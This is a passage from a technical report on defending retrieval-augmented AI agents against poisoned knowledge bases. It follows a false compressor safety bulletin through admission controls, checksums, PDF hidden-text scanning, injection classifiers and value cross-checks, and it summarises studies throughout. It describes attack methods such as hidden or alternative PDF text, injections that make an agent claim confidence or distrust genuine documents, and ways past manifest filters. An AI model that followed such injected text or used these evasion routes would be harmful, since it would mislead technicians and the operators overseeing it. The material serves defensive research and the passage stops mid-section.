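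An operator that already tests its agent by planting harmless false values in a private copy of its knowledge base can test the full attack the same way. It needs four versions of the copy: one clean, one with the false value, one with an injection and one with both. Comparing the version with both to the one with only the false value shows how many more wrong answers get past the gate because of the injection. Comparing the version with only the injection to the clean one shows whether the agent also stops flagging its ordinary mistakes.

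### When an injection helps the attacker

An injection helps an attacker most when the gate would otherwise have caught the false answer. The gate might catch it because the model also received the manual's figure of 10 bar and became less confident, or because the system prompt tells the agent to hand over every question about pressure safety, however confident it is. An injection might stop the agent from following that rule. So might a false statement that adjusting the valve is routine maintenance, which contains no instruction for a scanner to detect.

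If false content alone would get the answer through, the injection adds little. Let m be the gate's miss rate without an injection and o the chance that the model obeys one. Then:

P(not flagged) = m + (1 − m) × o

The table applies this to the compressor example. It uses the earlier rates for retrieval (0.9) and belief (0.5), the earlier miss rates for ordinary mistakes (12%) and false results (76%), and an invented value of 0.5 for o.

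| Miss rate without injection | Miss rate with injection | Unreviewed wrong answers per 100 technicians, without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 56% | 5 | 25 |
| 76% | 88% | 34 | 40 |

If the model follows the injected instructions only 2% of the time, the injection would add less than one wrong answer per 100 technicians in either case.

An injection also makes the bulletin easier to catch. Suppose a scanner never notices the false value but catches some of the documents that contain injections. Adding an injection then helps the attacker only if the scanner catches less than about 79% of those documents when the gate is good, or less than about 14% when it is poor. A company with a poor gate may therefore face bulletins that contain false content but no injection.

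An injection can also make the model less likely to use the document at all. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for ranked recommendations. Four covered the target brand, and Paeng altered one of them. The table shows how often the target product ranked in the top two.

| Model | No change | Persuasive text | Injection | Injection, persuasive text and a longer document |
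|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The injection helped the product with GPT-4o-mini and three newer GPT models. It backfired badly with Sonnet and Opus, even though persuasive text without an injection had worked well on Sonnet.

The altered document also undermined the brand's other three documents, which Paeng had not changed. Opus still recommended the product 28% of the time when Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand, but never when the altered document combined all the changes. Paeng links the effect to the Claude models' safety training, but the experiment can't separate that from other differences between the two companies' models.

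If a support agent behaved like Opus 4.6, an injection in the false bulletin might lead it to discount 13 bar and use the manual's figure. But Paeng suggests that an attacker could exploit this behaviour by planting an injection in a competitor's document to make the model avoid that competitor. Someone able to edit the compressor manual might use the same method to make the agent distrust the correct setting. The Claude models recommended other products without refusing to answer or reporting anything suspicious in their output, so an operator might get no warning that the agent had stopped using a genuine manual.

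Product recommendations are a matter of judgement, and a model may treat a pressure setting differently. Paeng also put all 40 documents into the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen when a retriever supplies only five chunks.

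## Upload approval, checksums and signatures

An admission process that keeps a poisoned document out of the knowledge base stops both the false values and the injections embedded in it, whichever model writes the answers. It lowers the first factor in the chain, P(document admitted), which the earlier compressor examples set to 1.

### An admission process

Suppose the compressor maker requires every new document to go through six steps, and someone tries to get the 13 bar bulletin past them.

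The uploader has to log in, and the system records the account along with the file. This stops strangers from planting text through a public form or forum, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password.

The file then goes into quarantine, a storage area that the indexing software can't read. Otherwise, the agent could quote the bulletin before anyone has approved it. Quarantine would also have weakened the front-running attack on Ask Astro, because the planted thread would still have been waiting for review when the attacker deleted the original.

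Next, a second person who knows the equipment reads the document. This is the only step where anyone checks whether 13 bar is right. The reviewer needs a source outside the knowledge base, such as the valve's design file or the engineer responsible for it. They should also read the plain text that the software extracts, because a formatted page can hide an embedded injection that the model will see. This review stops an insider who works alone, but it fails if two insiders work together or if the reviewer approves documents without checking them.

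After approval, the system calculates a checksum for the file and enters it in the manifest, a protected list of approved documents. This exposes any later change to the file, as long as the people who can edit documents can't also edit the manifest.

The indexing software accepts only files that match an entry in the manifest, so it rejects a bulletin that someone adds directly to the document folder. It also rejects an old manual once the company has removed its entry. Most other checks would accept an outdated manual because it is a genuine document.

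Finally, a log records who uploaded each version, who approved or rejected it, and when. The log makes repeated attempts visible, although it doesn't block them. If reviewers catch nine false bulletins in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A security team that investigates the first rejection may prevent the other nine attempts.

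The same invented catch rate would cut the earlier figure of 34 unreviewed wrong answers per 100 technicians to an average of 3.4. Nine bulletins in ten would be caught, but any that got through would still cause all 34.

This process suits manuals and service bulletins, which arrive a few at a time. Nobody can give the same attention to thousands of support tickets. A company can leave tickets out of the knowledge base, or keep them in a separate index that the agent doesn't use for safety questions.

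### Checksums and digital signatures

A checksum is a short value that software calculates from a file and can recalculate later to check whether the file has changed. A crude version could add up the numerical codes of the file's characters. The codes for 1 and 0 are 49 and 48, so "10" gives 97. The code for 3 is 51, so "13" gives 100, and the different total shows that the text has changed.

An attacker could easily get around a sum like that by changing 10 to 13 and making up the difference elsewhere, for instance by turning a 5 in the document number into a 2. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Its output is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different result. The function's design makes it impractical to construct a second file with the same checksum.

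Anyone can calculate a checksum, so it doesn't identify who produced the file. A digital signature provides some evidence of who did. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a mathematically linked public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's checksum to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the file and the publisher.

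If the valve supplier signs its data sheets, the compressor maker can confirm that a sheet came from the supplier and didn't change in transit. The compressor maker can also sign its own manifest, so that an intruder on the server that stores it can't add a valid entry without also having the private key.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the key. That person may have stolen it or may be an employee authorized to use it. Patil (2026) proves in *RAGShield* that checking signatures alone gives no protection against an insider with a valid key.

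#### The altered manual and the approved bulletin

Suppose an intruder changes the relief valve setting in the approved compressor manual from 10 bar to 13. The file's checksum no longer matches the manifest, so the indexing software rejects it. The check does not interpret the manual's content, so it would also reject the file if someone had merely saved it again in a program that updates a hidden date. A mismatch is therefore a reason to inspect the file, but it does not prove an attack.

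The false bulletin is a new document, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. If the reviewer approves it, the system calculates a checksum from the false text and adds it to the manifest. The checksum is valid, but it now protects the wrong figure, because if a colleague corrected 13 to 10, the file would no longer match its checksum.

Checksums and signatures can prove that a text is unchanged or which key signed it, but not that it is true. Checking whether the 13 bar figure is correct depends entirely on the human review, and the checksum will match the approved text even if the reviewer missed an error.

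A file's checksum also doesn't protect the copy of its text in the index. Someone with direct write access to the index could change a chunk and leave the manual untouched. A company can guard against this by storing a checksum for each chunk, or by regularly rebuilding the index from the listed files.

### The defence experiment on UK building standards

The thesis by He on the UK building standards tested a manifest alongside two other software defences. It used the knowledge base from the graph attack, with planted passages aimed at 72 of the 150 questions and the other 78 serving as a comparison. The system answered every question three times under each of the eight combinations of the three defences.

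The first defence was a filter that relied mainly on a manifest of the official documents and their SHA-256 checksums. When a question came in, the filter gave each candidate chunk a score:

score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × outlier

Similarity is the usual measure of how well a chunk matches the question, and α, β and γ are weights fixed in advance. A chunk from a listed file with a matching checksum got a trust value of 2, while a chunk that the filter couldn't trace to the manifest got −1. The outlier term lowered the score of near-duplicates with unusual length or style, and of chunks that only one of the system's search methods ranked highly. Only the highest-scoring chunks went to the model.

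The second defence checked the system's graph against a table of 145 approved values and rules, and removed relations whose numbers contradicted the table. The third was an answer checker, a small language model that compared each sentence of the finished answer with the sources it cited. If the sources didn't support a sentence, the checker withheld the answer and told the user to consult the original text.

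The next table gives the results. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in both accuracy columns, and the last column is calculated from the thesis's totals.

| Defences switched on | Attack success rate | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 88% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 93% |
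| Value table | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer checker | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 20% |
| Manifest filter and value table | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 89% |
| Manifest filter and answer checker | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Value table and answer checker | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 26% |

Before the experiment, the thesis set a pass mark for the full defence. The attack success rate had to be no higher than 10% and no more than half the undefended rate, which together meant a limit of 7.9%. Six of the seven defended combinations met this limit, and the two with a 0% success rate look like the best.

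The defenses with a 0% attack success rate are among the worst for anyone who needs an answer. The usual scoring counts a refusal as a failed attack, so a system that refuses everything would also score 0%. The manifest filter alone let through a few attacks, but it doubled the share of targeted questions that the system answered correctly, and the system refused none.

In a support agent with a review gate, withheld answers would go to a person, so the answer checker would still prevent some harm. But reviewers would also get most of the ordinary questions, because with all three defences on, the checker withheld 73% of the answers to questions that no one had attacked.

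#### The answer checker and the value table

The answer checker never detected a contradiction in the main experiment. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm a sentence. LightRAG, the software the system ran on, cites whole files, so the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A checker that received the exact paragraph behind each sentence might do much better, so the result is evidence only against this design.

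The filter raised accuracy on targeted questions by 44 points on its own, but by only about 15 when the answer checker was on, because the checker still withheld answers that the filter had made correct. A company that tested each defence separately and added up the benefits would badly overestimate their combined benefit. Two later runs, which corrected faults in the checker and the value table, showed the same overall pattern.

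The value table had no measurable effect. It covered only about half the questions, and it could remove relations from the graph but not the planted text chunks. The attack also relied on claims about where a rule applied, so there were few false numbers to catch. The compressor bulletin does contradict an approved number, so a table like this might be more useful against it, but the experiment can't show that.

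#### How the filter worked, and its cost

The filter removed planted chunks because their files weren't in the manifest. It didn't check whether any passage was true. In one run with all the defences on, the candidates included about 55 planted chunks per targeted question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document.

The thesis also reports tests of attacks designed with knowledge of the defences. None did better than the ordinary attack, but rewording a passage was unlikely to help against a manifest. An attacker would have to get the document listed, so the defence still depends on the reviewer.

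In the version of the filter used for the main experiment, accuracy on a clean knowledge base was the same with and without it. The thesis set the acceptable loss at five percentage points in advance, and the test ruled out a loss above 4.64, so the filter passed narrowly. A version that used a different graph search in its outlier test lost 32 points. The manifest can't have caused that loss, since every genuine chunk had the same trust value. A company might do better without the outlier test, though the thesis didn't test the manifest check by itself.

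The experiment tested the defences only against the graph attack, not against the more successful text attack or the invented amendments. The filter ignores content, so it should also remove chunks from those attacks if their files aren't listed.

#### Text that got past the filter

With only the filter on, five of the 216 answers to targeted questions still gave the attacker's value, although none of them cited a planted chunk. The filter checked chunks but not the short descriptions in LightRAG's graph, so the planted text still reached the answers through those descriptions. LightRAG writes them when it indexes a document, merges those from several documents, and keeps no record of which document supplied which part.

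The thesis records everything the model received, three times for each of two questions on which the attack had succeeded in a later run. In all six captures, the false claim was in the graph descriptions but not in the text chunks.

The same leak appeared in a test with a real document, a 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance. The thesis indexed the amendment and tested 20 questions that depended on it, with the filter on throughout.

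| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the knowledge base | 3 of 20 |
| Indexed, but not in the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| Indexed and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving a genuine amendment out of the manifest did no harm, but the filter failed to keep the unlisted text from the model. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment had distinctive wording, that wording reached the model through the graph descriptions. A forged amendment could reach the model the same way.

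The remedy is to check the manifest before indexing, as He recommends. If the compressor maker checks it only when a technician asks a question, the bulletin will already have left traces in the graph. The same could happen with summaries, cached answers or anything else that software derives from the documents.

Removing unlisted text also seems safer than labelling it. He cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which labels showing each source's credibility cut the success rate of a graph attack from 89.2% to 45.7%. The model could still read the poisoned text and often used it.

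### Admitting documents before the checks are finished

Some knowledge bases take in new material all day, and their operators don't want to wait for every check. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes making each new document visible to the retriever at once, but only for a fixed time. If the document passes its checks within that time, it stays visible; otherwise, the system hides it until it passes. Each document gets only one trial period.

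The time that an unchecked document stays visible has an upper limit:

E ≤ T + δ

Here E is the exposure, T is the time allowed and δ is the delay before the retriever stops returning a hidden document. With one database, T was one second and δ was usually below 0.43 seconds, so the delay could add more than 40% to the exposure.

The limit holds only if the timer runs separately from the checks. When Xu and colleagues put the timer and the checks in the same queue and created a backlog 50 times longer than T, unchecked documents stayed visible about 50 times as long as permitted. With a separate timer, they disappeared on time.

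The researchers then tested the method with 600 posts from old internet discussion groups, five sets of questions and a few planted passages. The table shows how often the retriever returned a planted passage for the targeted questions during a backlog. Each figure is the median across the five question sets.

| Policy | Planted passages returned |
|---|---|
| Admit at once, with no checks | 49 |
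| Admit at once and check later, with no time limit | 34 |
| Admit at once, with a one-second limit | 7 |
| Check before admitting | 0 |

The time limit made no difference when the checks kept up with new arrivals. The retriever returned planted passages three times with the limit and three times without it.

With early admission, genuine documents became visible within three milliseconds during the backlog, compared with 6.3 seconds when the checks came first. But every genuine document that the researchers followed ran out of time before its check and then disappeared, typically for 5.3 seconds. Xu and colleagues recommend checking first for applications that can't tolerate such gaps.

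A time limit also can't correct a bad check. The study's detector caught 125 of 128 planted passages of the kind it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 that used another method of disguise. It also rejected 65 of 320 genuine posts. Any planted passage it approved stayed visible however short the time limit.

The compressor maker's main difficulty is that software checks take seconds, while an engineer's review may take two days. A one-second limit would hide almost every document long before the engineer opened it, but a two-day limit would leave a false bulletin in use for two days. Hiding the bulletin later wouldn't reset a valve that a technician had already adjusted. Early admission therefore makes sense for tips on pairing the compressor with a phone app, where a brief mistake does little harm, but not for pressure settings.

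### When a genuine safety bulletin is urgent

Reviewing documents before the agent can use them can also be dangerous, because it delays urgent corrections. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that some of its tanks are cracking and lowers the relief valve setting from 10 bar to 8 bar. While the bulletin waits in quarantine, the agent keeps recommending 10 bar. If the review takes four hours and five technicians an hour ask about the setting, 20 of them get advice the manufacturer already knows is unsafe.

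Admitting every urgent bulletin immediately would spare those 20, but would expose just as many to a false one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, waiting is better on average only when more than half of urgent bulletins are false. In most companies nearly all of them will be genuine, so always reviewing first could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

The company can avoid this choice by having software send every question about a safety setting to a person, from the time someone uploads a bulletin about that setting until the review is over. Engineers then have to take 20 calls, but the agent gives nobody a wrong figure, whether the bulletin is true or false. Someone with a login could upload fake bulletins to overload the engineers, but the log would show which account uploaded them.

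The word "urgent" in a document shouldn't shorten its review, because an attacker can write it too. For urgent documents, the engineering department can phone an on-call reviewer, who can call back on a known number to confirm. This shortens the wait without weakening the check.

### Official advice

Official guidance supports most of these steps, but much of it concerns AI applications in general. In August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, intended for developers, system architects and security teams. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that data and model poisoning ranks fifth and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings rank ninth. A poisoned knowledge base could fall under either. The list is community guidance, and companies are not required to follow it.

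OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, the previous edition's entry on the second of these risks, names insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data and recommends detailed access controls on the embedding store. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, doesn't cover RAG in detail. It refers readers to that entry and recommends measures including data validation and continuous monitoring for poisoning.

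OWASP also has a separate top ten for agents, which includes poisoned RAG stores under memory and context poisoning. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, advises validating material before it enters an agent's memory or context. It also recommends signed manifests, but for supply-chain components such as outside tools. A company that keeps a signed manifest of its service manuals is extending that advice to documents.

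A 2026 OWASP guide covers data risks and mitigations more broadly, from training data to user prompts and model outputs. OWASP's companion playbook will have twelve parts, the second of which covers classifying data and managing it from creation to deletion.

The US standards agency NIST lists data poisoning as an information-security risk in its 2024 profile for generative AI. According to He, the profile lists actions on governance, provenance and testing for each risk.

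The thesis's recommendations are more specific to document stores. Companies should treat the right to add documents as a special privilege, and accept even official amendments only through a logged process that verifies who submitted them. Answers should state the edition they rely on and its effective date, and a competent person should check any safety-critical value against the governing document.

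## Scanning documents for hidden instructions and false values

While a document waits in quarantine, software can scan it and point out anything suspicious to the reviewer. "Content scanning" covers both finding text directed at the model and finding false claims. A scanner that catches all text directed at the model will still pass a bulletin that wrongly gives the relief valve setting as 13 bar, because the bulletin is written only for the technician.

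*CleanBase* (2026) found that DataSentinel, a detector built for prompt injections, missed many more of the documents designed specifically to poison RAG systems than of those carrying general injections. *CleanBase* attributes this to detectors examining each document in isolation and looking for explicit instructions. Xu and colleagues also say that injection detection does not by itself prevent knowledge poisoning. They count only four papers that mainly defend the knowledge base itself, compared with 42 on poisoning attacks.

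### Text that the reader can't see

The text that software extracts from a file can include things a reviewer doesn't see on the page, such as white words on a white background, words too small to read, comments and metadata.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injections and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. In their full collection, which included two other sources, about 70% of injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Website operators had planted most of the injections on their own sites, and some targeted customer-support agents. A company that crawls supplier websites could therefore import an injection even if nobody targeted the company.

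Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that compares the two versions of a document:

1. The tool checks each block of extracted text against a list of typical injection phrases, allowing for different wording.
2. If a block looks suspicious, the tool makes an image of the part of the page where the block should appear.
3. Character-recognition software reads the words in the image.
4. The tool raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the image.

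PhantomLint found the hidden injection in all 113 real documents that contained one. It raised three false alarms in 3,257 conference papers (0.09%) and took about 68 seconds per paper. The perfect detection rate probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because Murray found most of the documents by searching for known phrases, some of which were also on the tool's list. That list was written for CVs and academic papers, so a company with a support agent would need to add phrases about confidence and human review.

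A file can also mislead the model without hiding anything. PDFs can carry alternative text for screen readers, so a page could show 10 bar while the extracted text gives 13 bar. A reviewer who read only the page would approve the correct figure, and the agent would quote the false one. PhantomLint would miss this because the false sentence doesn't resemble an injection and the tool ignores numbers when it compares the page with the extracted text.

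In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) identified 25 ways a PDF's extracted text can differ from the visible page. Between 12 and 21 of them worked on each of the seven commercial AI services they tested. One PDF extractor with a built-in safety filter stopped only three of the 11 methods that hide text and none of the methods that don't.

The strongest defence was to turn every page into an image and extract the text from that, but the system has to do this for the whole document. None of the 25 attack methods worked on Gemini 3's web chat with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked with a document of 120 pages, a length that a compressor manual could easily reach. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to a text extraction method that uses fewer resources for long files.

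They also built a faster scanner that inspects a PDF's internal structure. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for reading the pages as images. It flagged about 0.5% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web for possible hidden text. It also flagged 6.8% of academic papers for unusual fonts, so a company would probably want to treat some warnings as more serious than others.

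File structure matters because ordinary text extraction discards the evidence that a sentence was invisible. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) trained a detector on both the structure and the text. It missed two of 973 files with injections and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones (4%). Meta's PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injections. All the files were computer-generated and one page long, so these results may not hold for real manuals.

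Extraction can also turn a correct document into a false one without an attacker. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) reports that every mainstream converter tested discarded visual marks such as highlighting and strike-through. If an engineer crosses out an old valve setting and writes the new one beside it, the agent may receive both as current. Comparing the extracted words with those on the page could miss this error, since the crossed-out setting appears in both.

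### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

The simplest way to find an injection is to search for phrases that attackers often use. This takes little enough computing power to run on a billion web pages, but only 43% of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in their main crawl were real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

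Pattern rules also miss many attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) estimates that they catch at most 35–45% of subtle injections in outside material. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested basic rules that caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged 22.9% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects.

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of injections and harmless text. It gives each text a score, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alarm. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 such classifiers on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant doing office, travel and banking tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and BIPIA uses emails, tables and code.

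The table shows six of the classifiers. The middle columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at each classifier's default setting.

| Classifier | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | False alarms, τ-bench, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% | 0.7% |
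| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% | 0% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% | 66.9% |

No classifier did well on all three. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, which explains its 95% on BIPIA. Liu concludes that classifiers work on text whose form resembles their training examples, and that training on the attack's wording helps much less. The injections in τ-bench were in product names inside short database records, which look nothing like a service bulletin. A company therefore can't assume that Horizon-Labs would catch 100% of the injections in its own documents.

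Detection also depends on the purpose of the injection. An instruction to report high confidence changes how the model answers the user's own question, and BIPIA includes a group of attacks with that kind of goal. Sheltron caught 87% of them. Liu asked a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters to judge whether each text contained an injection, and it caught 1%, possibly because Liu's prompt included an instruction to look for unwanted actions.

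Long documents also cause detection errors. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on papers, CVs and emails. Two detectors flagged every document and two flagged none. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41–95% of the harmless documents, although it had raised no false alarms on τ-bench. The original Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of harmless documents but missed 42–98% of the injections.

Recent general-purpose models are not an easy substitute for a small detector trained to find injections. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 flagged 19–28% of harmless web pages, while a trained detector flagged 1–7%. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it when detection was its only task. A separate scan can therefore catch injections that the answering model would follow.

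All these detection rates come from fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector will probably get past it more often.

### False alarms in technical manuals

Technical manuals are full of commands, which can make it hard for a scanner, as well as the model, to tell injected instructions from genuine ones. A genuine service bulletin may even include an instruction for technicians to disregard an earlier procedure, worded much like an injection, and a short extract may not show who the instruction is for.

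*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of the flagged texts contained language that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation of system commands.

Some tools delete suspicious text automatically, which can be worse than a false alarm. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of a filter removing the numbered baking steps from a cookie recipe. The same mistake in a compressor manual could delete the step for releasing the tank pressure. Having the scanner hold the whole document for a reviewer is safer.

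Formatting can also make a classifier flag harmless text. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the harmless software instructions in Liu's test, but only 5.6% after the markup for tables, badges and links was removed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that flagged nearly every document on unfamiliar subjects, including those without injections.

The company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the scanner on manuals that engineers have already checked, since almost every alarm will be false. This test takes little work and is a better guide to how the scanner performs on the compressor maker's documents than any public benchmark.

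### Why embeddings and signatures miss a changed number

To find false values, a scanner has to compare a new document with something the company already trusts. The embeddings the system already calculates are poorly suited to this comparison because they mostly reflect a passage's subject, which stays the same when a pressure is changed from 10 bar to 13.

Patil measured this with passages about US taxes and benefits. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the old and new passages, where 1 is the maximum. Across 174 such changes, the average similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Larger changes were no easier to detect with the first model, which averaged 0.9989 both for changes of less than 1% and for changes of more than 100%.

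The explanation is partly arithmetic. Many embedding models represent each token as a list of numbers and then average the lists. Suppose a passage has n tokens, the changed figure takes up t of them, and B is the largest change in any one token's list. Then:

change in embedding ≤ (t / n) × B

If "10" is one token in a 300-token chunk, replacing it with "13" moves the average by at most B/300. The model treats the two figures as different symbols, so B doesn't grow with the numerical difference between them. The formula assumes that the other tokens' lists stay the same, which isn't strictly true of modern embedding models, so the measurements are better evidence.

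Signatures don't help against an insider with a valid key, who can sign the altered document too. Patil therefore argues for checking the values themselves.

### How RAGShield checks a value

RAGShield, the system that Patil built, turns each number in a document into a claim with four parts:

claim = (entity, attribute, value, unit)

For the false bulletin, this would be (relief valve, opening pressure, 13, bar). The entity would also need to include the compressor model, or the system might compare settings for two different machines.

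RAGShield extracts claims with fixed text patterns. Some find dollar amounts and percentages, 120 identify what a number refers to, and 16 identify attributes such as "single filer". Many sentences give a number without naming its subject, so a second pass takes the subject from a nearby sentence. The second pass also matters for manuals, where a heading may name a valve and the line below may say only "set to 10 bar".

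The system then looks up the same entity, attribute and unit in a registry of claims from other documents. If it finds no match, it tries a broader search. It calculates the share of other sources that agree:

κ = number of other sources that agree / number of other sources

RAGShield labels a claim with at least two other sources "verified" if κ is above 0.8, "suspicious" if κ is 0, and "disputed" if κ is in between. A claim with only one other source is also suspicious if that source disagrees. A claim with no other source is "unverified". RAGShield replaces passages that contain disputed or suspicious claims, but lets unverified claims through. It can compare a claim with other sources when a document arrives or after retrieval.

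Another check flags changes that come at an unexpected time. Tax figures normally change on a published schedule, so a new deduction in June would stand out. Service bulletins can appear at any time, so the compressor maker could instead check whether the engineering department has recorded a change to the valve.

#### The test on tax documents

Patil tested RAGShield on 2,742 passages from five official US tax publications. The 430 attacks came from 86 genuine values, each changed in five ways, including increases of $1 and $1,000. RAGShield caught all 430, while a defence based only on embeddings missed 351.

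The perfect score covers only 86 of the registry's 199 distinct values, the ones that appeared in at least two places. The system may have had nothing to compare the other 113 with. The patterns had also been expanded to fit these same publications, so they would probably miss more in other documents.

The false-alarm test was even easier. RAGShield raised no alarms on 100 general passages, but none of them contained the kind of number it looks for, so the test doesn't measure how often it would flag a genuine tax document or service manual.

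Patil rewrote the numbers in seven ways, and 43 of the 139 altered values (31%) got through. The patterns did not recognise numbers written as words, abbreviated amounts or percentages of another figure. Patil argues that these forms would also be harder for a language model to use. That may be true of percentages, but a current model should be able to interpret "thirteen bar" easily.

The patterns would need a lot of work before they could work on a compressor manual. They do not cover pressures, and the registry search requires matching units, so it would not match a false setting in pounds per square inch to the true one in bar. The company would have to convert every pressure to one unit and treat 10 and 10.0 as the same number. In a small test with a complete RAG system, RAGShield corrected seven of eight answers and failed on the other because one source gave $185 and another $185.00.

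### The relief valve value

The table applies RAGShield's rules to the compressor case, assuming that the patterns read every document correctly and all sources have equal weight.

| New document | Other sources | Share that agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False bulletin, 13 bar | Manual, valve data sheet and factory test procedure, all 10 bar | 0 of 3 | Suspicious |
| False bulletin, 13 bar | Manual only, 10 bar | 0 of 1 | Suspicious |
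| False bulletin for a new compressor, 13 bar | None | No comparison | Unverified |
| Genuine correction, 8 bar | Manual, valve data sheet and factory test procedure, all 10 bar | 0 of 3 | Suspicious |
| False bulletin, 13 bar | Manual, 10 bar, and five earlier false bulletins, 13 bar | 5 of 6 | Verified |

The company wants the first two results. The check works even if the bulletin is presented as an update, because it compares only the figures.

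If only one document covers a new compressor, the scan has nothing to compare a false value with, so the value passes. The company could hold every unverified safety value until an engineer confirms it. It could also set limits that don't require a second document, such as a rule that no relief valve may be set to open above the tank's maximum pressure. For a tank rated at 11 bar, that rule would catch a false setting of 13 bar but not one of 10.8 bar.

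Any genuine correction contradicts the older documents, so it fails the check. If the system automatically replaced the 8 bar bulletin with the old manual, the agent would keep recommending a setting the manufacturer knows is unsafe. An alarm about a changed value should therefore go to an engineer, with the same temporary hand-over of questions as for any urgent bulletin.

The case in the last row could happen if the company built its registry from a knowledge base that was already poisoned. Patil acknowledges that the method needs most sources to be honest. The company could avoid the problem by filling the registry from its design files, which the people who upload bulletins can't edit. Even then, the check would miss false guidance that contains no number, such as a procedure that leaves out the step for releasing tank pressure.

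### How many alarms for each poisoned document

Poisoned documents are probably rare, so even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company scans 10,000 documents, of which 10 are poisoned, and the scanner catches 80% of those. It finds eight. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless documents, it raises about 100 false alarms:

(8 + 100) / 8 = 13.5

The reviewer has to look at 13 or 14 documents for each poisoned one. The next table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming each alarm takes 10 minutes to check. All the numbers are invented.

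| False-alarm rate | Total alarms | Alarms per poisoned document found | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 2 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 108 | 13.5 | 18 hours |
| 5% | 508 | 63 | 85 hours |
| 20% | 2,006 | 251 | 334 hours |

Measured false-alarm rates range from 0.09% for PhantomLint to 19–28% for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. If one document in 10,000 were poisoned, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 126 alarms for each poisoned document it found. Someone who has already dismissed 125 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

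Splitting documents into chunks before scanning makes the problem worse. If a manual has 100 chunks and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm in the manual is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

Reviewers would then need to check nearly two-thirds of harmless manuals. A company should find out whether a scanner's quoted rate applies to documents or to chunks before working out how many reviewers it needs.

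The harm from the scanner's errors also depends on what reviewers would read without it. If an engineer reads every service bulletin before approval anyway, a false alarm wastes perhaps a minute, because it only points to a passage the engineer was going to read. With thousands of support tickets, the reviewer may read only those the scanner flags, and the two in every ten poisoned documents that it misses would enter the knowledge base unread.

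## Filtering and cross-checking passages when a question is asked

If the false bulletin gets past the reviewer and the scanner, software can still catch it between retrieval and the final answer. The system has only a handful of passages to consider by then, so it can check each one closely. But most of these checks compare passages with each other or with what the model learned in training, and there may be little to compare for one manufacturer's valve setting.

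### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a defence called RobustRAG, which stops one passage from affecting how the model reads the others:

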